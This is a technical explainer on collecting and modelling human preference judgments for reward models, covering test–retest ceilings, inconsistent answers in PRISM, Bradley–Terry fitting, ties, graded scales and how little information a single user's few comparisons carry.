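Cover and Hart's result on the nearest-neighbor method in machine learning gives the same bounds. The method predicts an item's label by copying that of the most similar item in the data. With unlimited data, the most similar item is in effect a repeat of the item being labeled, so the method's error rate equals the rate at which two independent answers disagree. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses the result to bound how well any attacker could guess which website someone is visiting, and *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) gives both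 the upper and the lower bound.

A model's accuracy can exceed test–retest agreement, because both answers in a retest can vary while the model's prediction stays fixed. Researchers sometimes treat test–retest agreement as the limit anyway. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a model that predicted 72.8% of strong preferences as approaching the test–retest figure of 73.9%, but the best possible accuracy could be as high as 84.6%, which would leave considerable room for improvement. The ceiling is also uncertain because the sample is small. The confidence interval of 57% to 77% for overall agreement corresponds to ceilings from 69% to 87%.

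#### When the two answers are not independent

If people remember their first answers and repeat them to be consistent, both agreement and the apparent ceiling rise. If someone repeats remembered answers for a share q of comparisons and judges the rest afresh, the observed agreement is q + (1 − q)a, where a is the agreement of fresh judgments. If participants in the memory study had repeated remembered answers for one comparison in five, their fresh judgments would have agreed 60% of the time, and the ceiling would fall from 80% to 72%.

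Some evidence suggests that people remember their choices poorly. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each chose between two AI responses to 20 prompts and explained some of their choices. On four prompts, the page asking for the explanation showed the response they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. The page appeared less than a second after they chose, but participants spotted only 9% of the 200 swaps. Memory is unlikely to be much better three days later. However, the page didn't show the other response, and participants who trusted the page had little reason to object. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted the response they had actually chosen, so they may have remembered something without noticing the swap.

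Real changes in taste have the opposite effect. If Omar starts sleeping well before the second session, he may now pick the brief answer. Anyone who knew how he was sleeping could have predicted both choices, but they count as a disagreement and lower the calculated ceiling. A model with that information could in principle exceed that ceiling.

### Are the answers preferences at all?

The ceiling measures how predictable a person is but doesn't explain why they waver. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some human feedback doesn't reflect a preference at all. They draw on two lines of research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggested that many had no opinion to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others argued that people often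 construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale.

| Type | What produces the response | Example: one person's scores for the same text | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
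| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever seems important | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the task or isn't paying attention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | Fix the task or screen the participants |
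| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Use it for training |

To find such cases in PRISM, the researchers looked for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had scored. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

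Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, but they had selected those cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common any type is in the data as a whole. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the text. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other pleasantries as non-attitudes, but someone might dislike an over-cheerful greeting on some days. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

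PRISM's repeated scores are also weaker evidence about how consistently people compare answers. Someone who scores the same greeting 10 once and 100 another time may be using the scale differently, and might still choose it over a rude greeting every time. Wu's experiment is closer to the usual task of comparing two answers. One participant preferred an answer explaining the link between Lucifer and the planet Venus, then was shown the rejected answer as if it were their choice and praised it as specific and accurate. Wu takes such cases as evidence that people construct preferences while giving them. The cases show that people can readily justify a choice they didn't make, but the first choice may still have reflected a real, if mild, preference.

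#### Filtering out inconsistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that made the same request in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

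People who were less consistent than the median rated prompts as less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent people, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These results count against the view that inconsistency is random noise that averages out. They don't show that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. The scale may also partly explain the link, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, removing inconsistent people could amount to removing those who rate prompts as less harmful.

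Filtering out inconsistent people makes even less sense for personal rewards. If an engineer removes Ruth's answers because she is inconsistent, there is nothing left to learn her taste from. It is better to keep both of her answers to a repeated pair, because if she chose a different response each time, that is evidence that the reward gap between the two responses is small.

#### The reply from random utility theory

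Random utility theory, a standard account of inconsistent choice in economics, supports keeping inconsistent answers. It assumes that a person has a stable value for each option, that a random disturbance is added to each value at the moment of choice, and that the person picks the option with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry model is one version of this theory. Under this model, if Ruth chooses the brief answer in 75% of contexts, she has a weak but real preference for it, with a reward gap of 1.1. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) similarly treats decisions in economic experiments as noisy expressions of underlying preferences.

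Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences and agree that training on them can be defensible. But they object that random utility models don't separate such preferences from cases where the person has no preference at all, or where the answers vary systematically with something a model shouldn't learn, such as the wording or the order of the responses. Engineers could add noise parameters for individual people and items, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the cases need different treatment, which these parameters don't provide.

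The objection is stronger for systematic variation than for non-attitudes. If Omar flips a coin on every pair of greetings, a Bradley–Terry model with enough of his answers will correctly learn a reward gap of about 0. But he may supply only a dozen comparisons, and the model can then learn a preference from chance alone. More answers don't correct for a habit of clicking on the left unless the software also varies the order of the options.

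One can tell these apart by changing how the question is asked. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* considers people who choose directly between a safe and a risky option and also state what an option is worth to them. Under the paper's basic assumptions, a person with a stable preference should favor the same option more than half the time with both methods, though not equally often. By analogy, a weak preference for brevity should remain when the order of the responses changes.

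### A procedure for checking consistency

Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal unreliable answers. When Wu reversed 10% of the choices in a training set of 160,800 comparisons, a reward model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. That is reassuring for a model trained on pooled data, but a model of Ruth's taste trained on 12 comparisons has far less data to offset the errors. A few checks built into data collection measure unreliability directly.

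1. Repeat about one comparison in ten, and pick the repeats at random before the person answers. Picking pairs that already look inconsistent would reveal nothing about the rest. Record each person's own answers. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, duplicated 10% of their pairs in a study of Indian languages, but used the majority verdict of three people. If three people each have an 80% chance of choosing the same favorite, each repeats their own choice 68% of the time, while their majority verdict repeats about 81% of the time.

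2. Leave a gap. Qiu and colleagues put at least 12 other items between a pair and its repeat, which is practical within one session. Repeating other pairs a few days later makes memory less of a problem but gives taste more time to change, so it is useful to have both.

3. Swap the order of the responses. If Omar always clicks on the left, he will appear perfectly consistent when the order stays the same and perfectly inconsistent when it changes. Average order effects can be small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favored the response they saw later by 5.1%, but an average can hide a few people with strong habits.

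4. Include some identical pairs. An attentive person should call them a tie, and someone who repeatedly prefers one side has a habit or isn't reading. Qiu and colleagues gave each person two identical pairs, and 46 of 48 similarity ratings were the maximum of 5. The other two were 4.

5. Allow ties, and report how they count. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people agreed with each other about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. The same choice of rule can change a test–retest figure, so it is best to report reversals and moves to or from a tie separately.

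These checks measure a group's consistency more precisely than any one user's. Someone with a 75% preference on every pair repeats 62.5% of their choices on average and someone with no preference repeats 50%, so distinguishing them reliably would take more than 100 repeats. Two repeats from Ruth are too few to tell which describes her. Two repeats from each of 200 users, however, would estimate their average test–retest agreement to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough for a useful estimate of the ceiling.

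## Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model

After collecting and checking Ruth's choices, an engineer looks for rewards that explain them. The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the rewards that make her actual choices as probable as possible.

### The likelihood and its gradient

Take one comparison, and let w be the response Ruth chose and l the one she rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that choice was

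p = σ(r(w) − r(l))

If her answers are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of these numbers. Engineers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = sum over all comparisons of log σ(r(w) − r(l))

A model that gives every choice a probability of 50% scores log 0.5, or −0.69, per comparison. Better predictions bring the score closer to 0.

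The *gradient* shows how to change the rewards to raise this total. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so each comparison pushes the chosen response's reward up and the rejected one's down with strength 1 − p, the probability the model gave to the choice Ruth didn't make. Surprising choices therefore change the rewards much more than expected ones. For example, if the model gave the brief answer a 95% chance, the push is 0.05 if Ruth picks it and 0.95 in the other direction if she picks the detailed answer.

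Elo chess ratings work the same way. A player gains many points for beating a much stronger opponent and few for beating a beginner. Fang and colleagues describe the Elo update as a single gradient step on the Bradley–Terry likelihood after each game. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) derives a multiplier of the same form for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

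A misclick is also surprising, so it gets a strong push too, though never one larger than 1.

### From a table of items to a neural network

The simplest reward function is a table with one number per item, like the ratings of players in a tournament. Fitting it is ordinary logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Each item has its own input, which is +1 if the item comes first in the pair, −1 if it comes second and 0 if it isn't in the pair. The fitted weights are the rewards, so the weighted sum is the difference between the two items' rewards.

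Suppose Ruth compares answers A and B on ten nights and picks A eight times. Only the gap d = r(A) − r(B) matters. Each of the eight wins pushes d up by 1 − σ(d), and each of the two losses pushes it down by σ(d). The pushes balance when

8 × (1 − σ(d)) = 2 × σ(d)

so σ(d) = 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1, and d = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With more items the same principle holds: at the best fit, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each item as it actually had.

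A table is no use for most language model data. According to Fang and colleagues, Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset has 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, so a table would need 320,000 separate rewards, and a typical response appears in only one comparison.

A neural network computes the reward from the prompt and the response instead. The likelihood stays the same, but the gradient now applies to the network's parameters:

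(1 − p) × (∇r(x, w) − ∇r(x, l))

Here ∇r(x, w) is the change in the parameters that raises the chosen response's score fastest, and ∇r(x, l) is the same for the rejected response. The update raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, and it is larger when the model had given that choice a lower probability. Zhao calls reward model training "logistic regression on reward differences". If the engineer trains only the final layer, it is literally logistic regression, and its inputs are the differences between the two responses' features (the numbers the network computes to represent each text).

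The model scores all responses with the same parameters, so Ruth's choice of a brief answer about sleep may also raise the scores of brief recipes. This lets the model predict her choices on new prompts, but it may predict wrongly if she prefers long recipes.

### When one response wins every time

If Ruth has compared A and B only three times and picked A each time, the log-likelihood is 3 log σ(d). Its slope, 3 × (1 − σ(d)), is positive for every d, so the estimate of d grows without bound. The model then predicts that she will choose A with probability 1, which three choices can't justify.

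The usual remedy is *regularization*, which penalizes large rewards. One form of it assumes, before seeing any choices, that the gap comes from a standard normal distribution, so that it is probably between −2 and 2. The engineer then maximizes

3 log σ(d) − d²/2

The second term is the logarithm of this *prior* distribution, up to a constant. The maximum is at the gap d where 3 × (1 − σ(d)) = d, which is about 0.88 and gives a 71% chance of choosing A.

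| A's record | Gap without a prior | Predicted choice of A | Gap with the prior | Predicted choice of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 100% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 3 of 3 | infinite | 100% | 0.88 | 71% |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.90 | 71% |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 100% | 1.63 | 84% |
| 80 of 100 | 1.39 | 80% | 1.31 | 79% |

The prior largely determines the prediction after three comparisons but hardly matters after 100. If the engineer doubles the prior's standard deviation to 2, the prediction after three wins rises from 71% to 85%. Ruth's three choices can't show which standard deviation is right, so the engineer has to choose it from other evidence, such as how strongly people tend to prefer one response to another.

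Another kind of prior has the same effect as adding imaginary comparisons to the data. If the engineer adds one imaginary win for each answer, three wins out of three become four out of five, and the estimated gap is ln 4 again.

Unanimous results are common when each person makes few comparisons. If Ruth has an 80% chance of choosing A, three comparisons will all go the same way 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). People rarely see the same pair three times. If Ruth makes 12 choices on 12 different prompts, every response has either won or lost its only comparison, and a table of scores has no finite estimate for any of them. Fang and colleagues cite the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. For every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Otherwise, the table has no unique finite estimate, even with the arbitrary zero point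 fixed.

Sharing parameters doesn't remove the problem. If a model scores responses with six adjustable weights and Ruth makes her 12 choices by flipping a coin, there is still a 50% chance, barring coincidences in the responses' features, that some setting of the weights fits all 12 choices perfectly. Doubling those weights would then improve the likelihood, and so would each further doubling. A large neural network can fit far more choices, so engineers stop its training early or penalize large parameters.

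### What comparisons cannot determine

Regularization gives a finite answer where the data alone don't, but some quantities stay unknown however many comparisons people make.

Pairwise comparisons don't determine the average reward for each prompt, because the likelihood depends only on reward gaps within a prompt. When rewards are stored in a table, engineers fix the average by convention, for example by making each prompt's rewards add up to zero. Unless they add a similar constraint to a neural network, its average reward for each prompt depends on its starting parameters and the details of training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to set a score above which a response counts as good enough.

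An engineer also can't separate the size of the rewards from the noise in the choices using comparison data alone. Suppose the true rule is σ(d/τ), where a larger τ means more erratic choices. Doubling both d and τ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model in effect sets τ to 1 and measures rewards in units of noise. If Ruth's tastes stay the same but she becomes twice as erratic, her 80% preference for A falls to 67% and her estimated reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.69. If the estimated gaps are smaller for Omar than for Ruth, the engineer can't tell whether Omar has milder tastes or pays less attention.

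#### Responses that no comparison links

If Ruth prefers A to B and C to D, her choices don't show whether she prefers A to C. When each item has its own separate score, two items' scores can be meaningfully compared only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Language model data form at least one disconnected group per prompt, and adding comparisons within the groups will never connect them.

Fang and colleagues argue that this is not a problem when all the rewards come from one shared function. The function fills gaps in the data using features the responses share, but the engineer is relying on the function's form wherever data are missing. If Ruth has only seen pairs in which both answers are the same length, we can't learn from her choices how she feels about length, although the model will still score long and short answers differently.

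*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) quantifies this concern. For two candidate reward functions, it divides how much their reward gaps differ on the compared pairs by how much the functions differ on the responses the model will have to score. The smallest such ratio over all choices of the two functions is the data's *connectivity*. It is zero if two functions give the same reward gap for every pair in the data but differ on the new responses, because the data then can't be used to tell which function is right.

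They tested the idea by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and testing them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82.2%. The next most accurate, at 78.4%, was trained on the dataset with the highest connectivity, even though that model learned the smallest reward gaps. Models trained on the two safety datasets scored 74.0% and 74.8%. The less connected of these two datasets gave the slightly better score, so connectivity didn't fully predict accuracy. The test labels came from another reward model, not from people.

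The pairs a user compares should differ in the features that the personal model will later need to judge. Twelve comparisons that vary length, tone and layout are more useful than twelve that vary only length, unless length is all the product can change.

### How the assumptions fail

The likelihood above assumes independent answers, a single scale, no cycles and no ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for engineers, lists most of these assumptions as limitations of the Bradley–Terry model, along with a tendency to reward longer responses. It gives no data on how often these limitations matter.

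Comparisons are not independent when one judgment produces several of them. If an InstructGPT contractor misread one response while ranking nine, all eight pairs containing it could be wrong. Treating the pairs as independent can still give reasonable rewards, but it overstates the amount of evidence. The same is true if Ruth sees a pair three times and repeats the answer she remembers.

**Order effects** also distort choices. To estimate them, engineers add a constant b to the gap d when A is on the left and subtract it when A is on the right. Suppose Omar picks A nine times out of ten on the left and six out of ten on the right. Then d + b = ln 9 and d − b = ln 1.5, so d is 1.30 and b is 0.90. Without the position term, the engineer would estimate a gap of 1.10 from the 15 wins in 20. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026)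 fits one position term across many features of a text, which needs less data than estimating a separate term for each.

Length is harder to deal with because Ruth really does like short answers. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends removing the influence of length from the rewards, which makes sense if people use length as a shortcut, as some of the lawyers in the legal benchmark may have done. But that correction is designed for a pooled reward model, and in Ruth's case it could remove the clearest preference in her choices.

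A single scale gives a response the same reward whatever appears beside it, but a person's judgment of the response can change with the comparison. A detailed answer about sleep might look thorough next to a vague one and bloated next to a concise one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes preference cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons.

Cycles are the clearest violation of the model, but it rules out much more. If Ruth prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the score gaps are 1.39 and 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2.39, so the model predicts that she prefers A to C 92% of the time. Any model based on the difference between two scores, logistic or not, would require at least 80%, a property called *strong stochastic transitivity*. A true rate of 60% would violate it without creating a cycle.

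A single cycle in a person's answers is only weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. If three responses are equally good and Ruth chooses at random, her three comparisons will form a cycle 25% of the time. If the responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the comparisons will still form a cycle about 13% of the time under the model. However, the model makes both directions of a cycle equally likely, so if Ruth repeats the three comparisons many times and the cycles keep going in the same direction, that is evidence against it.

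Among these sources, the strongest evidence of such violations comes from language models rather than people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity in every combination of model and dataset. In one example about whom to sacrifice, a model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. People's choices about chatbot answers may be more or less consistent than this. Pooling choices from people who disagree can also produce cycles, even if no individual's choices contain any.

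More flexible models can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each response several numbers instead of one and combines them into a score for each pair. Swapping the two responses changes the score's sign. More flexible models also need more data. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so a model without restrictions has to estimate 45 probabilities, whereas Bradley–Terry has to estimate only nine differences in reward. Even nine is a lot to estimate from a dozen choices by one person.

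### What a wrong model recovers

The fit produces rewards even if no set of rewards can reproduce Ruth's choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities. Closeness means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

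This weighting can matter a great deal. Suppose Ruth prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. If she sees the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% everywhere. If she sees A against B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit changes completely:

| Pair | True preference for the first | Prediction, equal numbers | Prediction, A–B shown ten times as often |
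|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 50% | 76% |
| B against C | 80% | 50% | 36% |
| C against A | 80% | 50% | 36% |

The model now predicts the common pair well but predicts the wrong preference in the other two, even though Ruth's tastes are the same and only the engineer's choice of pairs has changed. When the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the choice of pairs affects how quickly the estimates improve but not the values they converge to.

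Pukdee and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16 items. They built two sets of choice probabilities with the same best-fitting rewards, but only one set fitted the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons grew, the estimated rewards approached the same values in both cases. But with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the set that didn't fit the model, compared with 2.8 points for the set that did.

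With 128 comparisons, the errors were 6.9 and 10.2 points. In this simulation, too few comparisons hurt a correct model about as much as the wrong assumption hurt a model with plenty of data. The researchers chose how badly to violate the assumption, so the numbers won't apply to real people. But they suggest that for one person with a few dozen answers, a shortage of data may well be a bigger problem than the shape of the formula.

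The same paper gives a condition that an engineer can check in advance. The Bradley–Terry model fits if the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt are like independent draws from two separate pools. A response's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the chosen pool to its frequency in the rejected pool. If someone produced each chosen response by editing the rejected one, as happens when an engineer turns Ruth's corrections into comparisons, the two are far from independent, and the model may not fit.

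How much a wrong model matters depends on its use. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. To choose the best of several answers for Ruth, an engineer doesn't need to know whether she would prefer it over the others 70% or 90% of the time. Sun and Shen propose training an ordinary classifier instead. A curve with a slightly wrong shape does little harm to the order. Cycles in her preferences do more harm because they leave no right order to find.

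### Adding ties and degrees of preference

Suppose Ruth compares two similar answers, A and B, 100 times. She calls them equal 90 times, picks A eight times and picks B twice. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) mentions two simple ways to treat ties in chatbot rankings, dropping them or giving them their own weight. Dropping Ruth's ties leaves A with eight wins out of ten and a reward gap of 1.39, as if she were never indifferent. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives A 53 wins out of 100 and a reward gap of 0.12.

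A better method is to model the ties. In 1967 Rao and Kupper added a threshold c, which the reward gap has to overcome before the person is likely to state a preference:

P(A preferred) = σ(d − c)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − c)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

If c is 0, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. For Ruth's 100 answers, the best fit is d = 0.72 and c = 3.17. The positive d means that she leans toward A, and the large c means that the difference seldom matters to her. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that a tie is most likely when the reward gap is small. A later model by Davidson uses a different formula for ties but treats wins and ties in much the same way.

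Without a tie button, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit shrinks every gap toward 0 if people flip a coin between responses they consider equal. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove this using the Rao–Kupper model in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. In Ruth's case, the fit would estimate a gap of 0.12 instead of 0.72. The smaller gap correctly predicts her forced choices, 53% of which go to A, but doesn't distinguish indifference from inconsistency. Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning worked better with the tie model than without it, though language models, not people, labeled the ties.

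#### A scale from "much worse" to "much better"

Extra thresholds extend the method to degrees of preference. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply ordered logistic regression, a standard statistical method for graded answers, to reward models. One can picture the person adding random noise to the reward gap and reporting the interval in which the result falls. With thresholds at 0.5 and 2 in each direction, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives these probabilities:

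| Ruth's answer | Gap plus noise | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is much better | above 2 | σ(d − 2) | 27% |
| A is slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | σ(d − 0.5) − σ(d − 2) | 35% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | σ(d + 0.5) − σ(d − 0.5) | 20% |
| B is slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | σ(d + 2) − σ(d + 0.5) | 13% |
| B is much better | below −2 | 1 − σ(d + 2) | 5% |

The engineer fits the rewards and thresholds together by maximizing the total log probability of the answers people gave. The thresholds have to stay in order, so the software learns the distances between them and forces these to be positive. It can also make the thresholds symmetric, so that "A is much better" and "B is much better" require reward gaps of the same size.

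Estimates can become infinite here too. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training answer in the correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 always improves the fit. They prevent infinite estimates by penalizing the squares of the thresholds.

Earlier methods set the corresponding numbers by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Other teams have counted strong preferences up to three times as heavily as weak ones, or treated a rating of "significantly better" as a 95% chance of preferring the higher-rated response. An engineer has to guess these values again whenever the answer scale changes, whereas the ordered model learns its thresholds from the data.

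Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods using three language models, two training datasets with answers on a seven-step scale, and two benchmarks. The symmetric version of their method had the best average score in seven of the 12 combinations. With Llama on one benchmark, it scored 84.3% against 80.2% for the best earlier method, but it was behind in some other combinations. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact answer 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time.

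They also report that the new model's mistakes were much smaller than those of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model: the average wrong gap fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Some of this may be a difference in scale, because the penalty on the thresholds discourages large rewards and the ordinary model had no such penalty. The drop in the number of mistakes, from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on scale and is better evidence of improvement.

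People use these labels differently, which makes personal rewards harder to learn. The ordered model could have separate thresholds for each person, but a seven-step scale has three even in the symmetric version, and a dozen answers are too few to estimate them well along with the rewards. With shared thresholds, Ruth's habit of saying "much" would inflate the estimated strength of her preferences. For a new user, it may be safer to record only which option they prefer, or that the two are tied, since this requires only one threshold.

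## How much one person's answers can reveal

Researchers often test personal reward models on two datasets. PRISM has only a few dozen judgments from each of many people, while a dataset of Reddit summaries has thousands from each of a few workers. An ordinary chatbot user is much closer to someone in PRISM in the number of judgments they provide.

### How many comparisons people give

The inconsistent scores that Ghafouri and colleagues examined come from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They collected it from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They asked each person for six conversations with chatbots: two on any topic, two about the person's values and two about something controversial. The person typed an opening prompt, up to four models answered it, and the person scored each response on a slider that ran from "Terrible"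 to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the person didn't see. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and gave two responses to each later message. The task took 70 minutes on average, and participants scored 68,371 responses, or about 46 each.

These are scores, so researchers have to turn them into pairwise comparisons. Suppose Ruth gives four responses 80, 65, 62 and 20. Researchers can form six pairs from these scores, or keep only the pair scored 80 and 20. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models, they used a tie threshold of 5 points, so 65 and 62 would count as equal. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* keeps only the highest and lowest scores from each round. That gives about 18 comparisons per person, half of which are used for testing.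 It also removes pairs with similar scores, which probably makes the remaining choices easier to predict.

Other researchers got different counts from the same data. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) set aside half of each person's conversations for testing and had fewer than four comparisons per person left to learn from. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had an average of 22.1 comparisons per person for the 1,232 people in its training data and 14.5 per person for 139 new users. Comparisons for prompts after the opening one are also less informative, because both responses come from the same model, which makes them more alike and their scores closer together.

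PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same responses. This makes it hard to tell a difference in taste from a difference in subject. Kirk and colleagues found some groups that had asked nearly the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Across such groups, people still had different preferences.

In the summarization data, workers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Rezk and colleagues had 2,097 comparisons for each of ten workers in their training data and 100 for each of 31 others. At 30 seconds each, 2,097 comparisons would take more than 17 hours.

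People vote on Chatbot Arena while using chatbots for their own purposes, and few of them vote often. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) found that only 115 of 13,383 users in a public release of the data had voted at least 25 times. Those 115 users had each asked an average of 59 different questions.

### From answers to bits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A pairwise comparison without a tie option has two outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. It carries less if the person is inconsistent. If Omar follows his own preference with probability p, the most that one answer can tell an engineer about that preference is

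information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One answer can reveal up to 1 bit about a person's preferences if he is perfectly consistent, and nothing if he answers at random. The 68% test–retest agreement in the memory study implies that he picks the option he prefers at most 80% of the time. At that rate, one answer can reveal up to about 0.28 bit.

At no more than 0.28 bits per answer, fifteen answers carry at most about 4.2 bits. Each bit can halve the number of possibilities, so 4.2 bits can separate at most 2^4.2, or about 18, equally common types of user. Ten independent two-way preferences, such as brief or detailed and formal or casual, define 1,024 types. Identifying someone's type would then take 10 bits, or at least 36 answers.

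The calculation assumes that Omar's answers are independent given his type and that he is 80% consistent on every pair. If he is instead certain about 36% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest, he repeats his choices just as often, but each answer carries up to 0.36 bit on average, which raises the limit for 15 answers to about 42 types.

In practice, an engineer will learn less than this limit. To reach it, the types' preferences would have to split evenly on every question, in a different way each time. If nearly everyone prefers the same response, an engineer learns almost nothing from Ruth's choice about how she differs from other people. An engineer also can't exceed the limit by making extra pairs from one set of scores. Four scored responses give six comparisons but have only 24 possible orders, so the comparisons carry at most 4.6 bits in total, even if the person is perfectly consistent.

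A few answers can still reveal a lot about a person when there are only a few types of people. Suppose everyone is either like Ruth or like Omar, the two types prefer opposite responses in every pair, and each person chooses the response their type prefers 80% of the time. The majority of three answers identifies a person's type correctly 90% of the time, and the majority of 15 does so 99.6% of the time.

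### How precise one weight can be

Most reward models use continuous weights instead of types. Suppose two responses differ only in that one is brief, and brevity adds w to Ruth's reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks the brief response with probability p = σ(w). How precisely can an engineer estimate w from n such choices?

The *Fisher information* of a choice measures how sharply it distinguishes between nearby values of w. Here it equals p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and never exceeds 1/4. Information from independent answers adds up, so n answers provide at most n/4. With enough answers, the standard error of the estimate, roughly the typical size of its error, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information:

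standard error ≥ 1 / √(n/4) = 2 / √n

The standard error of the estimate of w is 0.52 after 15 answers and 0.10 after 400. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, which means that Ruth picks the brief response 62% of the time. After 15 answers, the 95% confidence interval for w runs from about −0.5 to 1.5. She might pick the brief response anywhere from 38% to 82% of the time, so the engineer can't be sure that she likes brevity. After 400 answers, the range narrows to between 57% and 67%.

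| Data | Comparisons per person | Information at 80% consistency, at most | Standard error of one weight, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 3.8 | 1.1 bits | 1.02 |
| PRISM, new users, Rezk and colleagues | 14.5 | 4.0 bits | 0.53 |
| PRISM, training users, Rezk and colleagues | 22.1 | 6.1 bits | 0.43 |
| Chatbot Arena, active users | 59 | 16 bits | 0.26 |
| Summaries, new workers | 100 | 28 bits | 0.20 |
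| Summaries, training workers | 2,097 | 583 bits | 0.04 |

The formula assumes independent answers, a correct Bradley–Terry model and no prior. It is also a large-sample approximation, so the figures for the smallest counts are rough. One unit must stand for a fixed difference between responses, such as the difference between a brief response and a detailed one. If the responses differ by two units, the bound on the standard error halves.

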